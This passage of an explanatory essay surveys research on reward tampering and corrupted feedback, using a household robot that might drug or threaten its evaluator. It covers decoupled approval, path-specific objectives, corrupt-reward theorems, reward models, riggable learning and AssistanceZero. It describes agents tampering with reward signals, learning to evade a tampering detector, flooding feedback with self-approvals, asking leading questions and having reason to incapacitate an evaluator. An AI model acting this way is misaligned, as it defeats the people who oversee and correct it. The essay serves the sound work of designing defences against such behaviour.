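where δ(s, k) is the honest rating of query k in situation s, c is the corruption, and ∇log π(k|s) is the direction that makes k more likely. Because the agent picks the query independently of its action, the corruption contributes E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]. The last factor is zero, since probabilities always add up to 1 and making some actions more likely makes others less so. The corruption drops out on average. The method has cut the arrow from an action to the rating that decides whether the agent repeats it.

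The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and it fails for hedonium. A sober evaluator might approve 95% of the time when asked about tidying and 5% of the time when asked about being drugged. On the drug she approves of both 98% of the time, so the drug adds 0.03 to the rating for tidying and 0.93 to the rating for drugging her. The method still works fairly well. If she is drugged on half of all days, tidying leads by 0.45 instead of 0.90. The robot learns more slowly, and it stops learning if she is drugged all the time, but it has no incentive to drug her.

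A drug that made her crave the next dose would be worse. Suppose that, once drugged, she always approves of another dose and approves of tidying only half the time. Training then favors the drug if she is drugged on more than about 64% of days. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the ratings of queries about itself, and they suspect that their method can withstand such actions as long as the agent rarely chooses them. Even rare doses of a drug may be too many, because one dose a month could keep her drugged all month.

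They tested the method in a simulated 3D world described in *REALab* (2020), where the distance between two blocks encodes the rating and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the rating the agent saw ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

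| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the agent's own action, no look ahead | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval with no lookahead. An agent trained that way didn't seek out the blocks, but it tampered when it came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling then lowered the tampering rate to that of the agent with incorruptible rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Decoupling was less effective with Q-learning, a different learning algorithm, where it reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

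The penalty failed because the agent learned during training to evade the detector by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes, whereas the detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it.

The ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment shows how decoupling works with an evaluator who is nearly always right. A person would find the job harder, because she has to imagine the consequences of something that didn't happen. But if the query is described to her honestly, she can reject actions whose effects she would otherwise miss. For example, she can say no when asked whether the robot should push toys behind the sofa, even though she would never have noticed them there.

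Farquhar and colleagues regard their 2025 experiment with the frozen model as conceptually related to decoupled approval. But the failure in that experiment isn't evidence against decoupling itself, because the summary the model wrote still influenced its own score.

### Giving no credit for changes in the evaluator

Another approach lets the agent affect the evaluator but excludes from the agent's score whatever it gains by doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behavior. In the graph, this cuts every path from the agent's action to the delicate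 part, whether direct or through the rest of the world.

In the living room example, the delicate part is the evaluator's judgement. A robot that spends three of its ten days obtaining hedonium has seven left, but the method scores those days by the thumbs up that a sober evaluator would have given. Even if the robot goes back to tidying as well as before, it gets 7 × 0.68 = 4.76, against 6.80 for honest work throughout. Honest work still scores higher over a longer horizon, so the robot can be allowed to plan far enough ahead to organise the shelves.

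Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent that gets no credit for changing the person's position takes the long way. But when the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way.

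So the method removes the agent's reason to harm the evaluator but gives it no reason to protect her. If somebody else drugged her, a robot scored by her current state would stop tidying because she would approve anyway.

An agent can also do harm as a side effect. In a simulation of a recommender system, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate. The preferences still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove.

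The designer also has to decide what counts as delicate. If the list contains only the evaluator's standards, the robot still gains by threatening her, because frightening her doesn't change her standards. To prevent this, the list would have to include her fear or the safety of her records. If it includes everything she knows about housework, the robot gets no credit for teaching her to recognise a well-cleaned floor.

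The hardest part is working out what the undisturbed evaluator would have done. Beyond a single step, the designer can't establish this through experiments alone and needs a good simulation or further assumptions. If the robot has already drugged her, its score would have to come from a prediction of her sober judgement instead of the button she presses. A program has to make that prediction, and if the program relies on the robot's camera, the robot can again gain by covering the lens.

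## Treating the person's rewards as evidence

A program that predicts an evaluator's sober judgement has to learn her preferences, most obviously from the buttons she has pressed. A robot could do the same, treating each thumbs up as a clue to what she wants and acting on its best guess, rather than trying to collect as many as possible. It would then have no use for a thumbs up extorted by threatening a record, as long as it understood that she would have pressed the same button whatever the room looked like.

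### Why button presses are not enough

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the evaluator wants a tidy room, and hedonium makes her approve of things she doesn't want. Under the second, she is equally happy with a tidy room or hedonium. Both hypotheses predict that she will approve of tidy rooms when sober and of nearly everything when drugged. If the robot starts 90% confident in the first, it will still be 90% confident after a thousand presses, because each press was equally likely under both hypotheses.

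The robot's starting assumptions therefore determine what it does. Suppose keeping her supplied with the drug would take all its time, and honest work gives her a tidy room on 70% of days. The robot should drug her only if it is more than 70% confident in the second hypothesis. If its designer happened to start it at 80% confidence, no number of presses would correct the mistake.

Some ways of treating reward as evidence don't change the agent's choices. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that uses its rewards to learn what a person values. Suppose the agent always assumes that a situation is worth exactly the reward it receives there, so that a reward of 1 means a value of 1. The value it expects from any action then equals the reward it expects, so it makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser, including the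 choice to tamper with its reward.

### A model of corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. Every situation s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

where Cₛ is the corruption in that situation. Where nothing is wrong, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in the shower Cₛ turns every true reward into a 1. The model doesn't distinguish between a faulty sensor, a deceived supervisor and a hijacked signal. Its measure of failure is regret, the amount of true reward the agent misses compared with an agent that knew all the facts from the start.

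Their first result, Theorem 11, is that an agent can't learn the true rewards if the corruption can take any form. Every world the agent might be in has a mirror world, where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. In the mirror world of the living room, the evaluator likes clutter and presses the wrong button every time. A robot that tidies the room on 70 days out of 100 earns a true total of 70 in the ordinary world and 30 in the mirror world. The two totals add up to 100 whatever the robot does, so doing better in one world means doing worse in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst strategy.

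People would rightly dismiss the mirror world as absurd, but the robot can do so only if its designer has built in some assumption about how rewards go wrong. Theorem 16 shows that even quite strong assumptions may not be enough. Suppose the robot can reach any of ten places in one step and stay there. Their true rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the robot knows that at most two of the places give a corrupt reward. The place that appears to be worth 1 might really be worth 0.1, and vice versa. A robot that settles in the place that appears best would then lose 0.9 per step. For almost any starting beliefs, an agent that tries to maximise true reward can lose just as much in this way as one that maximises the reward it observes. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how often it would occur.

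If the agent has only the reward to go on, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it limit the damage by picking at random among all the places whose observed reward is high enough, rather than choosing the one that looks best. Its long-run regret is then at most about 0.06 per step, provided that at most 0.1% of places are corrupt, good places are plentiful, and the agent can stay wherever it likes. This method suits a rare fault like the one in the shower. It works less well against hedonium, because a drugged evaluator approves of every room, so a random choice among well-rewarded situations would often pick one in which she is drugged.

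### Asking somebody else about the same room

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns how good a situation is only while it is in it. If the evaluator is drugged in some situation, she only ever judges that situation while drugged, so the agent gets no other judgement to compare with hers. Decoupled feedback is a judgement about a situation other than the one the agent is in, so she can also judge the drugged situation while sober. The agent can use such judgements to work out which ones are wrong, whereas decoupled approval uses them to make corruption cancel out on average during training.

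Suppose the evaluator at home approves of an untidy room, but her sister in another town disapproves after the robot sends her a full description of it. Even if the robot knows that at most one evaluator is giving corrupt judgements, it can't tell which of the two it is. A neighbour's opinion would show which, because two of the three must be reliable and reliable evaluators agree. If the sister had also approved, the robot wouldn't have needed the neighbour, because at least one of the two sisters must be reliable.

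Theorem 19 generalises this. If at most q viewpoints are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a situation by majority vote from more than 2q viewpoints, so it needs three if one may be corrupt and five if two may be. A single viewpoint is enough if the agent knows it is safe, such as a careful evaluation in the laboratory where the robot was built. If every situation meets one of these conditions, the average regret per step of an agent that maximises expected true reward shrinks to zero over time.

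The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the judge stands, not on what she is judging. This assumption is reasonable for a drugged evaluator, since the drug doesn't affect her sister. It fails for dirt behind the sofa if all three judges see the same photograph of the front of the sofa. They will all make the same mistake, and adding judges who see the same photograph would not help. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of this kind need different assumptions. The limit q must also hold whatever the robot does. A robot that can reach the sister and the neighbour could corrupt them too, perhaps by accident.

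Everitt and colleagues expect stories and evaluations by a supervisor in a safe laboratory to work better than observations of a person's behavior when sensors are faulty. A person's behavior mostly gives information about situations she can reach from where she is, so the robot may not get enough viewpoints on more distant ones. Stories can describe any situation and are available almost anywhere, and the supervisor can evaluate any case put to her. Everitt and colleagues think agents with several kinds of evidence would be safest.

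### A reward model between the person and the agent

A designer who wants to use richer feedback needs something to turn it into rewards. That is the job of a reward model, which Everitt and Hutter treat as a third arrangement alongside a programmed reward function and a person with a button. The evaluator supplies data d, such as comparisons, corrections or demonstrations, and the reward model M learns from them. M then scores what the agent observes:

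rₜ = M(oₜ | d₁ … dₜ).

The formula again includes the agent's observation o, so the robot can again earn a reward by putting a photograph of a tidy room over its camera. It may also be able to tamper with something new, the data that train the model.

The evaluator can reduce the first problem by continuing to give feedback. When she reports that the room is a mess, the model learns that the image in the photograph doesn't mean a tidy room, and the reward falls. The robot must then either tidy up or find another trick. Suppose each new trick takes one unrewarded day to prepare and then earns a reward of 1 a day until the model corrects for it, while tidying still averages 0.68 a day. A trick that works for two days earns 2 over three days, or 0.67 a day, which is slightly less than tidying earns. If it works for three days, it averages 0.75 a day and is worth using. How well continued feedback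 protects against tricks therefore depends on how fast the model learns from her corrections and how easily the robot can think of new tricks.

Treating the person's rewards as evidence doesn't work at all if the AI controls the feedback. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that lets an AI manage its water, traffic and public funds. The AI learns from preferences that residents submit on a website, then discovers that it can submit preferences too. It approves of all its own actions, including submitting these approvals, until the residents' views hardly count.

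A designer could make the model learn more slowly, so that a flood of false feedback would take longer to change it. But the model would also learn more slowly from genuine corrections, so the agent would go on earning reward from the photograph over the lens for longer.

### Three ways to score a plan

Everitt and Hutter's solutions are for an agent that predicts what each plan would lead to and uses the reward model to score the prediction. The agent ignores the reward it will actually receive, so it gains nothing by overwriting that reward. But the designer still has to decide which feedback the reward model should have learned from when it scores a plan.

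In the table, h is everything the agent does and observes under the plan, including what has already happened. d is the feedback received so far, and d′ is the further feedback the agent expects if it carries out the plan. d* is the feedback it would have received under some fixed default behavior, and E is the average over what that feedback might have been. The last column gives the score for a plan to drug the evaluator and leave the room untidy for ten days. It assumes that the robot already has the drug, that the model has learned from sober feedback to score an untidy room at 0.05, and that it would learn from drugged feedback to score one at 0.98. Ten days of honest work score 6.8 in every row.

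| Reward function | Formula | Incentive to corrupt feedback | Main defect | Score for drugging her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | M(h \| d) | No direct incentive, if the agent ignores how later feedback will change its aims | The agent keeps changing its plans and doesn't anticipate corrections | 0.5 |
| Dynamic | M(h \| d, d′) | Direct incentive, if the model trusts its data | The agent can plan to receive feedback that raises its score | 9.8 |
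| Counterfactual | E[M(h \| d*)] | No direct incentive | The agent must work out what would have happened, and the default behavior may produce little useful feedback | 0.5 |

The stationary function is safe from the drug because the drugged feedback comes too late to affect the score. But the robot also ignores corrections it can predict. Suppose it knows the evaluator would be furious if it threw away her letters, but the reward model has learned only that paper on the floor is clutter. The robot will throw the letters away and stop only after she complains. Its aims also change whenever new feedback arrives, so it may keep abandoning half-finished work. Everitt and Hutter compare it to a person who keeps making dental appointments and cancelling them at the last moment.

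They also warn against letting this agent take account of how its aims will change. Judged by its current reward model, future feedback will only make the agent pursue the wrong thing, so it would have reason to stop the feedback, for example by incapacitating the person who gives it.

Under the dynamic function, the robot predicts the complaint about the letters and leaves them alone. It can also predict that a drugged evaluator would train the model to rate everything highly.

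*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, illustrates the counterfactual function with an example. Suppose people tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write an easy goal itself. But if they tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing its own note doesn't help, because that note isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

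In the living room, the default might be to tidy for an hour a day in a fixed order. The robot predicts what the evaluator would have said if it had followed that default, and uses this feedback to judge its real plans. It gains nothing by drugging her, because it would not have drugged her under the default. But a badly chosen default teaches the model little. If the default is to wait in the hall all day, the evaluator may never see a tidy room to approve of. Everitt and colleagues add in their paper on reward tampering that the agent may ignore a real correction if the evaluator would not have made it under the default.

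The table covers only the direct incentive, in which the agent corrupts feedback because of how the feedback will change its score. An agent can also corrupt feedback by accident. If the feedback is just a number and a robot bumps into its own reward button, the model learns that bumping into buttons is good, which leads the robot to do it again. None of the three formulas is enough to prevent this, because the robot never planned to mislead the model. Everitt and Hutter rely on decoupled feedback to break the loop, because a judgement given at another time or place can contradict the accidental reward.

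### A learner that cannot plan to fool itself

The dynamic function is dangerous because the agent may have information that the reward model lacks. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a robot finds it easier to make paper clips than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a leading question that she will almost certainly answer with "paper clips".

Suppose the reward model assigns a 60% probability to her wanting paper clips. If it takes every answer at face value, the leading question raises that probability to 100%, and the robot gets the easier job. Now suppose the robot and the reward model are a single system that reasons by the rules of probability. It takes into account that she would have given the same answer whatever she wanted, so the probability stays at 60% and the robot has no reason to ask. If it asks a neutral question instead, it expects a 60% chance that the probability will rise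 to 100% and a 40% chance that it will fall to zero, which averages to 60% again. The robot can learn from the answer, but it can't plan which way the answer will move its estimate.

Such a system scores a plan by

Σ P(R | h, d) R(h),

which adds up the plan's value under each reward function R that the evaluator might have, weighted by how probable that function is given everything the system has seen. It can plan ahead for feedback without a direct incentive to corrupt it.

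The main difficulty is that exact reasoning of this kind usually takes far too much computation. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the system never observes the evaluator's true preferences, so it can't learn from experience how her feedback relates to them. The designer has to specify that relationship. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but feedback that the agent has corrupted may not follow that pattern. If the designer's assumption doesn't account for drugs, the system may take a drugged evaluator's approval as sincere and act on it, even though it didn't plan the mistake.

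A designer who prefers separate parts can add a corruption test. For each reward function the evaluator might have, the test compares the probability the reward model assigns to it now with the average probability the agent expects the model to assign after the plan. The agent may carry out the plan only if the two are equal for every reward function. The neutral question passes because the expected probability for paper clips stays at 60%, while the leading question fails because it would raise that probability to 100%.

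An early version of the test in Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper applies to an agent that takes a single action. It allows an action only if the rewards the agent expects to observe afterward match the rewards it would expect from its beliefs about what the person values. The agent then chooses the allowed action with the best expected outcome by its current beliefs, and a higher reward reading no longer makes an action more attractive. The designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering.

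The test can also block honest learning. Suppose the robot has overheard the supervisor say that she wants paper clips, but the reward model hasn't received this information. The robot expects even a neutral question to raise the model's confidence to 100%, so asking fails the test. Sometimes every plan fails. One remedy is to compare the model's expected beliefs under the plan with its expected beliefs under a default behavior, instead of with its current beliefs. The robot can then ask its question if the supervisor would have given the model the same information anyway.

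### Assistance games can go wrong without deception

In an assistance game, the assistant has to learn the person's goal from what she does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the person's real goal and not on her feedback. The reward tampering paper similarly concludes that, under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. One assumption is that the feedback has no other effect on the world. That assumption would fail if, say, the manufacturer sent a more powerful battery to every robot with bad reviews.

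An assistant that doesn't want to deceive anyone can still end up in a corrupted situation and stay there. Everitt and colleagues (2017) construct a case with two places, such as a kitchen and a living room. The assistant can go to either or let the person decide. She prefers the kitchen. Her signals affect where they go only when they are in the living room, where a fault makes the assistant see her signal "stay here" whatever she does. Her attempts to leave for the kitchen succeed half the time.

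Two explanations predict what the assistant observes: either she is trying to leave the living room and it is misreading her, or she wants to stay and her attempts to stay fail half the time. A sensible assistant considers a fault in its perception less likely than no fault, so it concludes that she likes the living room and keeps her there permanently. Only her behavior in the kitchen could have corrected this conclusion, but although the assistant perceives her accurately there, her actions don't show which room she prefers.

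This example is more contrived than the robot in the shower, so Everitt and colleagues think assistance games may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learning. But the fault can also lie in the evaluator's behavior, not only in the assistant's sensors. An evaluator dependent on hedonium would keep seeking more of it, and an assistant that learned from her behavior could easily take this as evidence that she values it.

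### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong and colleagues object more broadly that an agent that acts while still learning what to aim for may be able to choose what it learns. In their example, a child asks a parent for career advice and accepts whatever answer comes first. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can shift the process's expected conclusion.

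An agent can manipulate some learning processes that aren't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so swapping doesn't rig the outcome. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so it swaps. Only an "uninfluenceable" process, in which the goal depends entirely on facts the agent can't affect, prevents this.

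The career example was tested on a small grid, where going north leads to money, going south leads to a stethoscope, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father stands one square away and the mother two. A standard learner adopts the first answer it gets and stays undecided if it never asks. A counterfactual learner's goal is whatever the mother would have said if the learner had gone straight to her. The table shows the rewards under the mother's answer.

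| What the parents would say | Standard learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard learner can already predict the mother's answer, but it can't count the money in full until it hears that answer. The detour to ask her reduces its reward whichever career is right. In the second case, it can predict that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoids asking, because it can give itself half credit for the money as long as it stays undecided.

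The comparison favors the counterfactual learner because Armstrong and colleagues defined the correct goal as the one its own default behavior would have revealed. If the father had been the better judge, the counterfactual learner would have done worse. The standard learner's refusal to ask is the stronger evidence, because both parents agree in that case and it still does the wrong thing.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, the agent can almost certainly rig it. This is a problem for the reward model, which needs an evaluator to keep correcting it so that the robot can't fool it with a photograph. The robot might try to influence each correction she makes. The alternative is to fix the whole learning process in advance, but then the designer has to define terms such as "ask" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent can't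 satisfy them in some unintended way.

### What developers use and what researchers have built

Developers have adopted the reward model more widely than any of the other ideas here. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote that the dominant way to build general assistants was to pretrain a model, train it on examples, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback or one of its variants. They noted that this method doesn't encourage an assistant to stay uncertain about what its user wants. An assistant trained to produce a highly rated answer in one turn has little reason to ask the user what they meant.

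In this kind of training, the reward model learns from people's judgements as evidence, but training only makes the assistant produce whatever scores well. Everitt and Hutter observe that agents trained without an explicit model for planning come closest to using the dynamic reward function, which leaves a direct incentive to corrupt feedback. This matters most when people keep rating the assistant while it trains. If developers collect all the ratings beforehand, the assistant can't influence them, but nobody corrects the reward model when the assistant finds an answer that the model overrates.

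Developers can also have another AI model judge the agent, as researchers did in the constitution and MONA experiments. An AI judge has advantages over a person because nobody can threaten its records or give it hedonium, and the developer can restore it from a copy if something changes it. But it judges what the agent shows it, so the agent can still gain by hiding errors or presenting them well.

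Adding more AI judges helps less than it appears to. Three copies of the same judge make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them is no more reliable than one judge's verdict. Different models trained on the same people's ratings may share those people's blind spots. Cross-checking requires judges that make mistakes in different situations, such as a person who inspects the room, a program that runs the code, and a model that reads only the final report.

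The more ambitious designs have mostly been either left unimplemented or tried only on toy problems. When Everitt and colleagues revised the reward tampering paper in 2021, they still listed practical, scalable algorithms as an important next step. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual learner was tested on a grid of twelve squares, and the most advanced test of decoupled approval was in a simulated 3D world.

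Assistance games have advanced the furthest. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without knowing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Their program, AssistanceZero, predicts what the player will do and which actions will turn out to be right, then searches ahead for helpful moves. In tests with a simulated player and new houses, it cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. A standard reinforcement learning method gave almost no help, because placing wrong blocks reduced its reward and it had learned to build almost nothing.

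Real players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one case it built the walls too high, but after the player removed a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

That is the behavior this approach is meant to produce, with a person's action serving as evidence of what she wants. But the experiment didn't test whether the behavior would survive corrupted feedback. During training, the software scored every block against the plan of each house, so the assistant had no feedback to corrupt. A designer building the same kind of assistant for a living room would have no finished plan to score it against.
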